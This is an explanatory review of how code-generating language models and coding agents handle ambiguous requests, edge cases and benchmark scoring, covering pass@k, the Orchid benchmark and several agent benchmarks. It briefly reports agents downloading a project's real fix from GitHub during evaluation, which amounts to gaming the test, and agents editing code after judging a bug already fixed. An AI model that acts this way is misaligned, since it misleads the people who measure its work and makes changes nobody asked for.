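# How code-generating language models perform on ambiguous requests, edge cases and unfamiliar tasks

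## Two kinds of input, and how generated code is scored

A code-generating language model takes a description of some software, usually in ordinary English, and produces source code to match. Like the models behind chatbots, it works by continuing text. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI's Codex, an early example, solved 28.8% of 164 small Python problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3, a general-purpose model of the time, solved none. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, a current model from Anthropic, passed 93% to 95% of 391 tasks from real Python projects, and 80% to 84% of a separate set of the 45 hardest.

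*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that scores like these come mostly from tasks that assume each request has one intended meaning. Real requests often have two possible meanings. The finished program may also receive an input that nobody anticipated, or the task may resemble very little of the model's training data. All three problems show up as failed tests, but they have different causes and remedies.

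### From request to code

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's current coding software generates text. The software first converts the request into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The software draws one, appends it and repeats the process, then converts the new tokens back into text. For the original Codex, the request consisted of a function's name and arguments plus a docstring, a short description of what the function should do. Generation stopped when the output began something new, such as a second function.

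Because the draw is random, the same request can produce different programs. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens come up. The model learns the probabilities in training. Chen and colleagues trained Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python files from public repositories on GitHub, the code-sharing site, so the data contained many examples of common Python idioms and hardly any code in obscure languages.

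A model on its own only turns text into text. It can output a request to run a command, but it cannot run the command, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. The software that runs the command is the harness, and a model inside a harness is a coding agent. Some writers call the harness a scaffold, and usage has not settled.

An agent works in a loop. The harness sends the request to the model. If the model's output is a tool call, such as one to list the files in a folder, the harness executes it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces a closing message to the user, which may be a report of finished work or, as Bolin notes, a follow-up question. The text gets longer with each round, and each model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can handle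 in one call. The harness also has to shorten the older material before the text exceeds this limit.

Unlike a bare model, an agent can look in neighbouring files for a detail the user left out, and it can run its own code and see whether it crashes. It also works from a much longer request than the user typed. According to Bolin, the harness puts tool descriptions, permissions, project instructions and the current folder before the user's message.

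### The request and the program input

In this field, "input" can mean either the request or the program input. The request is the user's words and any files and instructions that come with them, all of which the model reads. The program input is the data the finished program reads when someone runs it, perhaps months later and without the model.

Take the request "return the average of a list". A model will very likely produce something like this:

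```python
def average(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

The request is six words long. The program inputs are lists, for example [2, 3, 10].

A request for the "average" of a list of numbers is ambiguous. Most people who write "average" want the arithmetic mean, which is 5 for [2, 3, 10], but some want the median, the middle value, which is 3. Both readings give 2 for [1, 2, 3], so testing a program on only that list would not reveal the ambiguity. Yang and colleagues count a request as ambiguous only if two plausible readings give different outputs for at least one program input.

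Rounding is a case of missing information. The mean of [1, 2, 2] is 1.666..., and the request does not specify whether the user wants 1.67, 2, or as many digits as the machine can hold. The request is underspecified, even though no word in it has a double meaning. The practical result is much the same as if one did, since several programs fit the request but return different values.

Given an empty list, the code above tries to divide zero by zero, and Python stops with an error. An empty list is an edge case, a rare or boundary value among the program inputs, and a program can mishandle it even when the request is clear. If the user had added "return 0 if the list is empty", the crash would clearly be the model's mistake.

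But the user did not add that. Returning 0 and raising an error are both defensible. Python's statistics module raises an error for the mean of an empty list, while NumPy, a widely used numerical library, returns "not a number" with a warning. As long as the request leaves the result open, the empty list is an ambiguity as well as an edge case, and the competing programs differ only on this input. It would be unfair to count the crash against the model without first checking whether the request, or the files around it, specified a result.

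The writer of a request can also rule out an edge case explicitly. One of Chen and colleagues' problems opens with "Given a non-empty list of integers", so a program that crashes on an empty list still meets the request. Many requests have no such clause. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found that task descriptions in popular benchmarks were often too vague to determine what the code should do, for instance which values a function should accept or how it should handle errors. They also found that five of the reference solutions supplied with Chen and colleagues' problems mishandled corner cases such as an empty list or an empty string, so experienced programmers miss these cases too.

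Finally, suppose the user specifies everything (arithmetic mean, two decimals, 0 for an empty list) but wants the function in a programming language that only one company uses. The request now has one meaning, and the program inputs are ordinary lists. The task is out-of-distribution because the model's training data contained little or nothing in that language. The model may well use the right method but write it in the wrong syntax.

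### Hidden tests

Researchers once scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, but a correct program can be written in many ways. A loop that adds up the numbers one at a time looks nothing like the two-line function above, yet it computes the same mean. Chen and colleagues found that programs with the wrong behaviour often scored higher on BLEU, a standard measure of text overlap, than programs with the right behaviour. They argued for running the code instead. Problems in HumanEval, the benchmark they released, have an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test calls the program on one chosen program input and compares the result with the expected one. The model does not see these tests, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

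For the average function, the hidden tests might require 5 for [2, 3, 10] and 0 for an empty list. The benchmark's author has then chosen the mean over the median in the first test, and 0 over an error in the second. The two-line function crashes on an empty list, so it fails the whole task even though the request never ruled out an error. The second test is arguably faulty, and faulty tests are fairly common in practice. If the author leaves out the empty list, the crash goes unnoticed, which is why later researchers generated large numbers of extra tests.

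Agents are also scored with tests, but on larger tasks. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark Liu and Han took their tasks from, consists of issues that users reported in popular Python projects, which the agent tries to fix by editing the project's files. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others.

Hiding the tests does little good if the model can get the solution elsewhere. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand because GitHub, where their training data came from, already held solutions to many published exercises. Agents with web access can also look up solutions while they work. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the project's real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

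### pass@k

Since the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, researchers usually report an estimated chance. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the hidden tests. To estimate it for one task, they generate n programs, with n at least as large as k, count the c programs that pass, and compute:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

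C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs in which every program fails, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one success. The benchmark score is the mean of this result over all tasks.

Suppose a model writes five programs for the average function and two of them pass. For k = 1, the fraction of selections containing only failures is 3/5, so pass@1 is 0.4, the share of programs that pass. For k = 3, there are C(5, 3) = 10 possible selections and only one contains all three failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. For k = 4, pass@4 is 1 because only three programs fail, so any selection of four includes one that passes.

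Chen and colleagues showed that the shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.4)³, which gives 0.784, is biased. It treats the three programs as if the same failed one could be picked twice, and on average it comes out too low. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on generating code in several languages, uses Chen and colleagues' formula unchanged.

A high pass@k can overstate how often a user would get a correct program, though. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of an oracle that knows the tests and picks the best of k programs, and a user has no such oracle. When they drew 100 programs per problem from Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on single functions, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. When they instead picked the program to which the model had given the highest average probability per token, it was correct for 44.5% of the problems, which is much closer to what a user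 would get.

Ambiguity can also inflate pass@k. If a model writes ten programs for "return the average of a list", five that compute the mean and five the median, and the tests expect the mean, then pass@1 is 0.5 and pass@5 is 1 − 1/252, or about 0.996. Despite the near-perfect pass@5, half of the users given one of these programs would receive the wrong function. Where consistency matters, Anthropic recommends a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

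### Measuring a loss

Researchers usually measure the effect of an ambiguous request with a paired comparison. Comparing scores on separate sets of ambiguous and clear tasks is not enough, because the ambiguous tasks might be harder for other reasons. Researchers instead take one set of tasks, make an altered copy of each, and run both versions with the same model, settings and tests. Degradation is the difference between the two scores. Yang and colleagues define it as pass@k on the ambiguous version minus pass@k on the original, so a negative number means a loss.

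Such a loss can be stated in percentage points or as a relative decline, and the two give very different impressions. If a score falls from 80% to 70%, it loses 10 percentage points, which is a relative decline of 12.5% (10/80). The failure rate rises by half, from 20% to 30%. Yang and colleagues report the same average loss in pass@1 both ways, as 7.22 percentage points and as a relative decline of 16.25%.

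Measuring a loss in points or as a percentage of the starting score can change which model appears to have lost more. Liu, Xia and colleagues scored models from 2023 and earlier on HumanEval's original tests and again on a much larger set. GPT-4 fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, a loss of 12.2 points, while the small model InCoder-6.7B fell from 15.9% to 12.2%, a loss of 3.7 points. Relative to its starting score, however, InCoder lost more, about 23% compared with about 14% for GPT-4. Points are the safer default, reported alongside the starting score.

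Paired comparisons are still subject to chance. If a model solves 80 of 100 tasks before an alteration and 70 after it, the model may have failed ten tasks it had solved before and gained none, or failed twenty and gained ten. The second pattern is weaker evidence that the alteration had an effect. Liu and Han cite an earlier experiment in which an unchanged agent's scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across repeated runs.

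An agent's score measures the model and its harness together. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists results for Claude Sonnet 4 ranging from 64.9% in a minimal harness to 72.7% in its vendor's own harness, but these figures come from separate reports and are not well controlled. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. No harness was consistently best. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with nothing changed.

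In some cases, though, the harness does change the score. The model Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in one harness, and the drop coincided with answers cut off at the length limit, which that harness did not continue. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, restricted a model to a context window of 20,480 tokens, very small by current standards, and found that shortening old tool results and responding to stalled work raised complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a larger context window, the harness seems to affect cost more reliably than the score. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

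A gap of a few points between two single runs is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference, whether the runs differ in the harness or in the wording of the request. Liu and Han calculate that comparing two harnesses on 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while comparing them on 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

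## Ambiguous requirements and what they cost in accuracy

Plenty of loose wording does no harm. If a user asks for a program that "goes through the list and adds up the numbers", the program could start from either end, and for whole numbers the total is the same. Yang and colleagues therefore define ambiguity by its effect on output. They write R for a requirement, the software engineer's word for a description of what a program should do, and I(R) for the set of all its plausible readings. F_I(x) is the output that reading I calls for on program input x. The requirement is ambiguous for code generation if

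F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x) for some readings I and I′ in I(R) and some program input x.

A single such input is enough, as [2, 3, 10] was for the mean and the median. The definition is exact about outputs but does not specify what makes a reading plausible. It gives a reading that one user in a hundred intends the same weight as one that half of them intend, which causes most of the difficulty in measuring ambiguity.

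### Four types, and whether the second reading is real

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called Orchid by rewriting clear requirements to make them ambiguous. It covers four types of ambiguity, and the researchers illustrate each with a rewritten HumanEval problem.

Lexical ambiguity comes from a word with two meanings. In Yang and colleagues' example, a function named `filter_by_substring` should keep the strings that "contain given pattern". A pattern can be a literal piece of text or a regular expression, a notation in which `a*` stands for any number of a's, including none. Given the strings "aaa", "aa", "a" and "b" and the pattern `a*`, the function returns an empty list under the literal reading, because no string contains an asterisk. Yang and colleagues say it returns the first three strings under the regular-expression reading. Python's search would return all four, since "b"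 contains zero a's, but the two readings still give different results. The word "pattern" allows both readings, but the function's name and one of its parameters contain "substring", so a programmer who saw them would be unlikely to use regular expressions.

A request is syntactically ambiguous when its grammar allows two readings. In the example "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", "it" could mean the sorted list or the original one. Under the second reading, the program sorts the list, discards the result and returns the unique elements in no particular order, which few users would ask for. The example output is also doubtful. For [4, 3, 3, 1, 2, 5, 1], both versions return [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], because Python's standard implementation happens to put these small numbers in ascending order anyway. The word "unique" allows a better second reading, since it could mean the elements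 that occur only once. The program would then return [2, 4, 5], but that ambiguity comes from the word's meaning, not the grammar.

Semantic ambiguity, in which a whole phrase has two meanings, has the most convincing example. The request is to "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list of integers while keeping the order. In short form, the two readings are:

```python
def drop_repeated(numbers):   # [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5] -> [1, 3, 5]
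    return [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]

def keep_first(numbers):      # [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5] -> [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

Both are reasonable. Most programmers would probably write the second, but the original HumanEval problem requires the first. Orchid keeps the original tests, so a model that follows ordinary usage fails them.

The last type, vagueness, leaves out a necessary detail. Yang and colleagues give the example "Given a positive integer n, return the product of the digits", which they say could mean all the digits or only the odd ones. For 3526, these readings give 180 and 15. The original problem asked for the odd digits, but nobody could guess that from the new wording, which clearly asks for the product of all the digits. A model that returns 180 has therefore done what the user asked but fails the tests.

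Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, guard against this mistake. They delete information from tasks for agents and then run agents on the altered tasks. If every run fails but all of them end in the same state, a language model judges whether the agents correctly completed the task as now worded. If so, the researchers discard the variant as a "new task". In their example, deleting the age range turns a search for users aged 18 to 34 into a search for all users. Of 233 candidates from one benchmark of office work, they classed 18 as new tasks. Orchid's reviewers were supposed to apply a similar rule, that the original behaviour must remain a plausible reading, but they seem to have missed that the digits example breaks it. Four illustrations are too few to show how often that happened in the rest of the benchmark.

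### The ceiling for a model that cannot ask

Even a flawless programmer loses points on a truly ambiguous request. Suppose that a user means reading i with probability p_i, and that a model codes reading i with probability q_i and never makes a mistake in the code. The model has only the request to go on, so its choice is independent of what the user left unsaid. The chance that the two match is

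p_1·q_1 + p_2·q_2 + ... ≤ max p_i.

The left side is an average of the p's weighted by the q's, so it cannot exceed the largest p. A model reaches that limit only if it always writes code for the most likely reading.

If a request has two possible readings, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 of being the intended one, a model that always codes the likelier reading succeeds 60% of the time. A model that instead chooses each reading in proportion to its probability succeeds 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52).

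With two attempts, the sampler overtakes the consistent model. The consistent model writes the same program twice, so its pass@2 is still 0.60. The sampler fails only if both its programs follow the wrong reading, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 for users who mean the first reading and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 for those who mean the second. Its pass@2 is therefore 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76. The sampler's pass@5 is 0.96, while the consistent model's is still 0.60.

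A user who receives one program is better off with the consistent model, but pass@k ranks it lower for any k above 1. A larger k still helps diagnose failures. If a model loses points at pass@1 because its programs vary between readings of the request, most of the loss should disappear by pass@5. If the loss stays the same size, either the model consistently implements a reading other than the one tested, or the failures have a cause other than ambiguity.

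The ceiling applies to an average over users, but a benchmark fixes one reading per task. If a benchmark often fixes an unlikely reading, as in the digits example, a model that always makes the best guess will score below the ceiling. A model can also score above it if it has seen the problems before. Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Prompts Go Wrong* that many tasks in benchmarks like HumanEval overlap with training data. A model that has memorised the solution to `digits` may multiply the odd digits however the request is worded. Otherwise, a model needs more information to score above the ceiling, which an agent might find in the project's files or get by asking. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) and the benchmark Ambig-SWE measure how well models ask, which a later section covers.

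### What Orchid measured

Orchid's 1,304 Python tasks are the 164 in HumanEval+ (HumanEval with Liu and colleagues' larger test set) and the 1,140 in BigCodeBench, which use a wide range of library functions. DeepSeek-V3 wrote one variant of each type for every task, or 5,216 variants. In three separate roles, the model rewrote the requirement, checked that the result sounded natural and would change the code, and wrote down the competing readings. It revised rejected variants for up to five rounds.

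People then checked the 1,312 variants of HumanEval+ and of the first 164 BigCodeBench tasks one by one and revised the inadequate ones, which took over 246 person-hours. The other 3,904 variants were not checked this way, and Yang and colleagues report them separately. For each requirement, they had each of six models generate five programs, and they ran the same tests on the variants as on the original. The table gives pass@1 on the originals, in per cent, and the mean change over the four types, in percentage points, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

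| Model (release) | HumanEval+ | Change | BigCodeBench, checked | Change | BigCodeBench, unchecked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | 72.7 | −7.8 | 45.2 | −29.3 | 47.6 | −29.1 |
| CodeLlama-34B (Aug 2023) | 33.7 | −4.2 | 6.2 | −1.2 | 5.7 | −0.9 |
| Claude-3.5 (Jun 2024) | 76.7 | −12.7 | 41.2 | −3.5 | 45.2 | −3.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder (Sep 2024) | 69.2 | −5.6 | 42.8 | −2.2 | 44.7 | −3.1 |
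| DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | 81.2 | −6.2 | 48.1 | −4.8 | 50.0 | −4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | 77.7 | −2.8 | 33.9 | −4.2 | 31.4 | −4.2 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that ambiguity hurts the most advanced models most. This conclusion rests almost entirely on GPT-4's BigCodeBench results, where its score fell by 27 to 32 points under every type of ambiguity. Those eight results, out of 72, account for 45% of the points lost. Without them, the average loss drops from about 7.2 points to 4.4.

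There is good reason to suspect that something other than ambiguity caused GPT-4's losses on the BigCodeBench tasks. The syntactic variants of the checked tasks changed the other five models' scores by less than 2 points in either direction, but GPT-4 lost 28.7 points on them, nearly as much as on every other type of variant. On HumanEval+ its losses were ordinary, between 4 and 13 points. Its BigCodeBench losses also did not shrink with more attempts and were still 26 to 33 points at pass@5, so GPT-4 was not switching between two readings from one attempt to the next. It might have used the wrong reading every time, but it is hard to see why only GPT-4 would do so on tasks that gave CodeLlama and Qwen little trouble. A fault in the prompts, or in how the test software extracted GPT-4's answers to the rewritten tasks, would produce the same pattern, and the published figures are not enough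 to tell which explanation is correct.

Claude-3.5 has a similar outlier. It lost 31.1 points on the syntactically ambiguous variants of HumanEval+ but almost none on those of BigCodeBench.

Apart from these results, the loss in accuracy had little relation to model strength. DeepSeek-R1, the newest model, lost the least on HumanEval+. CodeLlama, by far the weakest, lost few points because its starting score was low, but those points were 12% of that score, compared with 4% for R1. Larbi and colleagues ran a similar paired experiment on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, and found that larger models were less affected than smaller ones.

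Their losses were also much bigger, at 20 to 40 points of pass@1. They had GPT-4 make descriptions ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and the edits were often drastic. One of their ambiguous descriptions replaces a triangular prism with a three-sided form "stretched across a distance", and the model they show computed the area of a triangle. This wording is more obscure than ambiguous. *ClarEval* (2026) reports a still larger gap for GPT-4o, an older model, which solved 8.9% of tasks before the ambiguities were resolved and 89.0% after. The gap was this large even though the researchers had corrected mismatched function names so that a wrong name would not count as a failure. Losses of 4, 30 and 80 points mostly reflect how much each team took out of the request, and none of them is an estimate of how much accuracy a typical user loses to ambiguity.

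Orchid suggests that the riskiest kind of wording depends on the tasks. On HumanEval+, vagueness caused the biggest loss in accuracy for every model except Claude-3.5, though some of that loss may come from variants like the digits one. On the unchecked BigCodeBench tasks, semantic ambiguity caused the biggest loss for all six models.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

If a request has two readings, a model that samples its answers should sometimes follow one and sometimes the other. Yang and colleagues measure this with a conflict rate, the share of pairs of answers to the same request that get different results on at least one test. For example, if three of five programs for "return the average of a list" compute the mean and two compute the median, they will disagree on a test with the list [2, 3, 10], whose mean is 5 and median is 3. Six of the ten pairs combine a mean with a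 median, so the conflict rate is 60%.

On HumanEval+, ambiguity raised GPT-4's average conflict rate from 14.1% to 28.3%, DeepSeek-V3's from 6.8% to 17.5% and Qwen-2.5-Coder's from 5.7% to 22.1%. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers treat such disagreement as a warning that a request needs clarifying. The earlier *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes how to sort a model's programs into clusters that behave alike and compute the semantic entropy, −Σ p·log p, where p is each cluster's share of the programs. The entropy is zero when all the programs behave alike and about 0.97 bits for the three-to-two split above. ClarifyGPT, which is older still, classes a request as ambiguous whenever the entropy is above zero.

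This rule can flag clear requirements and miss ambiguous ones. Programs also disagree because some of them have bugs. GPT-4's conflict rate on clear requirements was 14.1%, and the average conflict rate can't exceed the share of tasks with some conflict, so the rule would have flagged at least 14% of the clear requirements. For CodeLlama on the checked BigCodeBench tasks, it would have flagged at least 50% of them, and ambiguity did not raise the conflict rate. Comparing answers from different models helps little. On the same tasks, those answers conflicted in 51.0% of pairs when the request was clear and 57.3% when it was ambiguous.

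Disagreement above a model's usual level is some evidence that a request is ambiguous, but unanimous answers are little evidence that it is clear. In the earlier example, a model that always codes the likelier of the two readings has an entropy of zero and is wrong for 40% of users.

### Do models notice?

Yang and colleagues also used a fixed prompt to ask the models directly whether a requirement was ambiguous and, if so, to explain the ambiguity without writing code. GPT-4 graded the answers against the benchmark's notes, and in a sample of 50 its grades matched human judgement 96% of the time.

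Claude-3.5 flagged 97.0% of the lexical variants of HumanEval+ as ambiguous (its recall), but only 50.8% of its warnings were correct (its precision). If there were 100 ambiguous requirements and, as the pairing implies, 100 clear ones, it would have given about 191 warnings, 97 for ambiguous requirements and 94 for clear ones. These results are close to those of a program that labels every requirement ambiguous, which would have 100% recall and 50% precision.

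The other models were more selective but not by much. DeepSeek-V3 showed the widest separation, on vague HumanEval+ requirements, where it flagged 88% of the ambiguous ones and, by the same calculation, 63% of the clear ones. Some of these false alarms may be correct, since Liu and colleagues found that the original descriptions in such benchmarks are often vague themselves. The question is also leading, and a model that looks for ambiguity can find some in almost any English sentence. In Larbi and colleagues' version of this test, the models' verdicts correlated with the truth at between −0.1 and 0.55, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At least one model therefore did clearly better than chance, but none did well enough to rely on.

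Noticing an ambiguity helps the user little unless the model can also locate it. Yang and colleagues sorted answers into four levels, in which the model is unaware of the ambiguity, aware that something is ambiguous, able to locate it, or able to offer sensible readings or options. For vague requirements on the checked BigCodeBench tasks, GPT-4's answers were at the second level in 43.9% of cases, the third in 15.2% and the fourth in 21.3%. It gave a warning in 80% of cases but located the problem in only 37%. In one HumanEval+ example, the request is to shift the digits of a number "in a direction". GPT-4 correctly identified the missing direction but suggested no way to resolve it.

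### Results for newer models

None of the models in Orchid is newer than January 2025, and all are well behind current models. More recent paired experiments use agents on longer tasks, and most of these experiments remove information instead of adding a second possible interpretation.

Pu and colleagues applied their deletions to SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, and tested models from late 2025. When the models had no user to consult, pass@3 fell from 96% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 93% to 69% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 88% to 69% for GPT-5.2 and from 87% to 73% for Gemini 3 Flash. The size of these drops depends on which variants the researchers chose. Based on trial runs, they chose 31 variants on which every run failed, 34 with mixed results and 35 on which agents reliably worked out the missing detail.

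*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to Orchid for the models of 2026. It gave agents 48 computer tasks, such as repairing a broken Python installation or writing a report from access logs, with either the full instructions or one of six weakened versions. Five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6 and two of DeepSeek V4, worked in four harnesses, with three runs each. The agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with no stated goal.

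Newer models clearly still have this problem, but the drop in success exaggerates it. In one task, the full instructions ask for the number of lines in a file, while the ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary" of the file. The evaluator still accepts only the line count. Dozens of other summaries would be suitable, so even the best agent would rarely succeed without asking which one was wanted. Agents could send questions but got no reply, and a run that stopped to wait for one counted as a failure. Unanswered questions explain only a little of the drop. Huang and colleagues estimate that if every question had led to complete instructions, success with ambiguous goals would have risen to 31.6%.

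Results also became much less reliable across repeated runs. With full instructions, at least one of three runs succeeded in 85.0% of cases, and all three succeeded in 67.0%. With ambiguous goals, these figures fell to 39.7% and 10.8%. When an agent succeeded at least once on an ambiguous request, it usually failed on at least one of the other two tries.

In *AM-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest average success with full instructions but came last with ambiguous goals. With ambiguous goals, they succeeded at least once in three runs on 30.7% and 24.0% of cases, compared with 52.6% for GLM-5.3 and 51.6% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Yet DeepSeek V4 Flash nearly matched the GPT models on full instructions, succeeding in about 82% of runs. A high score on clear requests therefore does not predict whether a model will lose more or less accuracy on ambiguous ones, and anyone choosing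 a model for loosely worded work would have to test it on such work.

Current models also do much worse when they have to write whole programs from an incomplete request. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the 100 tasks in *SWE-Clar* from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. Given the complete requirements, GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the acceptance tests on 75% of the tasks, and GLM-5.3 Flash on 71%. Given only the client's incomplete request and the starting files, they did so on 6% and 5%. The tests run the software through a fixed interface, which determines how to start the program and how to format its data. The incomplete request does not fully specify this interface, so a program could do everything the client had in mind and still fail because it expected its data in a different format.

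## How models misread the context they are given

Some details missing from a request are known only to the user, such as whether "average" means the mean or the median when nothing else in the project computes one. An agent has to guess these or ask. Other missing details are easy to find in the project's code, the user's earlier messages or the behaviour of the running program, and an agent that gets one of these wrong has misread its context. For example, if every other statistics function in the project returns `None` for an empty list, the new one should probably do the same.

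Logs of real use are a poor guide to how often models misread context. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions between developers and agents, counts a misread intention only if the developer visibly objected. This leaves out wrong guesses that nobody noticed, so most of the useful evidence comes from controlled experiments.

### Common defaults in place of facts

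When information is missing from its context, a model often assumes whatever is usual. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) describes a case in which researchers asked an agent whether two pieces of code were equivalent, one calling `has_value()` on a variable and the other calling `IsEmpty()`. The agent assumed what the two functions did and gave a wrong answer. The names suggest opposites, but in many libraries a variable can hold an empty value, such as a string with no characters. The agent still reasoned incorrectly after the researchers supplied the definitions, so missing information was only part of the problem.

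That is a single case from 2025, but larger studies of newer agents find much the same habit. *Failure as a Process* (2026) traces failed runs back to the error that decided the outcome. The most common trigger, in 30.7% of cases, was an unverified assumption about the task or the machine. The agent's later steps followed logically from the assumption, so nothing in its reasoning looked wrong.

*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examines the claims that agents make while repairing code. Claims about what the task required were wrong 5.5% of the time, compared with 13.5% for claims about how the existing code worked and 14.7% for claims about how a fix would work. Only about one in nine faulty claims involved a wrong or nonexistent function, field or file. More often, the agent found the right function but misdescribed what it did.

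These figures can overstate how well agents understand requests. An agent makes no claim about a requirement it never considered, so the omission can't be counted as a faulty claim.

### Requirements implied by the codebase

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure these omissions, with 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java repositories (a repository is a project's files and their change history). In one task, a user of the data-cleaning tool OpenRefine reports that importing a tab-separated file strips spaces from the ends of values even when the trimming option is off. The same importer also reads comma-separated files, and its handling of those must not change, but the report doesn't mention them. An agent that changed the handling of spaces for every format would fix the reported problem but also alter behaviour that other users rely on.

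SWE-RPG scores requirements, planning and code separately, so it needs a reference answer for each stage. The reference for the code stage was the easiest to obtain, because the developers' own change and its tests already existed.

To identify the unstated requirements, Zhou and colleagues interviewed ten experienced engineers about what they need to know before coding, and sorted the answers into six categories, such as the scope of a change, interfaces and naming conventions. GPT-5.4 agents then compared each report with the repository and the developers' final change, and wrote question-and-answer pairs covering what the report left out. Another agent checked each pair against the evidence, and two of the researchers reviewed all the pairs. The average task has 4.5 such unstated points.

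An agent made the plans by dividing the developers' change into steps. A coding agent then had to follow each step and produce code equivalent to the matching part of the developers' change. If it couldn't, another agent revised the step.

Zhou and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in the harnesses Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. The agents solved 31.5% of tasks on average, and the best combination, Kimi K3 in OpenCode, solved 49.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol classified each failed run by the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong. Its classifications matched those of human reviewers in 46 of 50 sampled cases. Depending on the model and harness, missed requirements accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, coding errors for 7.4% to 37.4%, and planning errors for 5.5% to 17.8%.

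Missed requirements were the largest loss for most combinations, but the method is biased toward that result. A run that missed a requirement counts only as a requirement failure, even if it would also have contained a coding error. The reference answers also draw on the developers' final change and the discussion around it, which the agents never saw. An answer can be consistent with the repository but impossible to infer from it, so some of the "missed" requirements were probably choices that only the developers could have known.

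The verdicts also depend on what the transcripts contain. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about the same share of tasks in Codex (40.5%) as in Claude Code (39.3%), but requirement failures made up 26.4% of its runs in Codex and 40.5% in Claude Code, while coding failures made up 23.9% in Codex and 7.4% in Claude Code. The harness may change how the model fails, but the difference could also arise because the transcripts show different amounts of reasoning. OpenCode's transcripts covered the fewest points of the reference plans, yet OpenCode had the highest average success rate, so an agent can evidently edit the right place without first writing down where it is.

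Still, the pattern of omissions suggests that much of the loss was avoidable. All three harnesses did best on the overall purpose and scope of a change. In Codex, the agents covered only 42.0% of the points about code structure and naming and 41.9% of those about the meaning of data structures, though an agent can often look up both.

### False premises and needless changes

A request can also contain a false statement. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) added plausible but wrong explanations of bugs to reports from GitHub. In one run, the agent followed the wrong explanation despite evidence against it and made a redundant change to the `make_bytes` function. Some other agents checked the evidence and formed their own view of the cause.

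Bug reports often describe bugs that no longer exist, because someone has already fixed them or because two people reported the same problem. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied the correct fix before the agent started. The agent should then have left the program alone, although it could still add tests or edit comments and documentation. Five models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, made needless changes to the code in 35% to 65% of cases.

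The instructions made a big difference. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone, in per cent.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5 | 36.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is absent, say so and change nothing | 80.5 | 88.5 |

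Telling the agent to reproduce the bug did not help unless the instruction also covered what to do if there was no bug. Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check Sonnet's transcripts for whether the agent identified the problem as already solved. The rates were similar, at 79.5% of runs under the third instruction and 81.0% under the fourth. But under the third, the agent left the code alone in only 65.5% of runs. If the checker is right, the agent edited the code in at least 14% of those runs even after identifying the problem as solved. However, the checker's precision was only about 80% against human labels.

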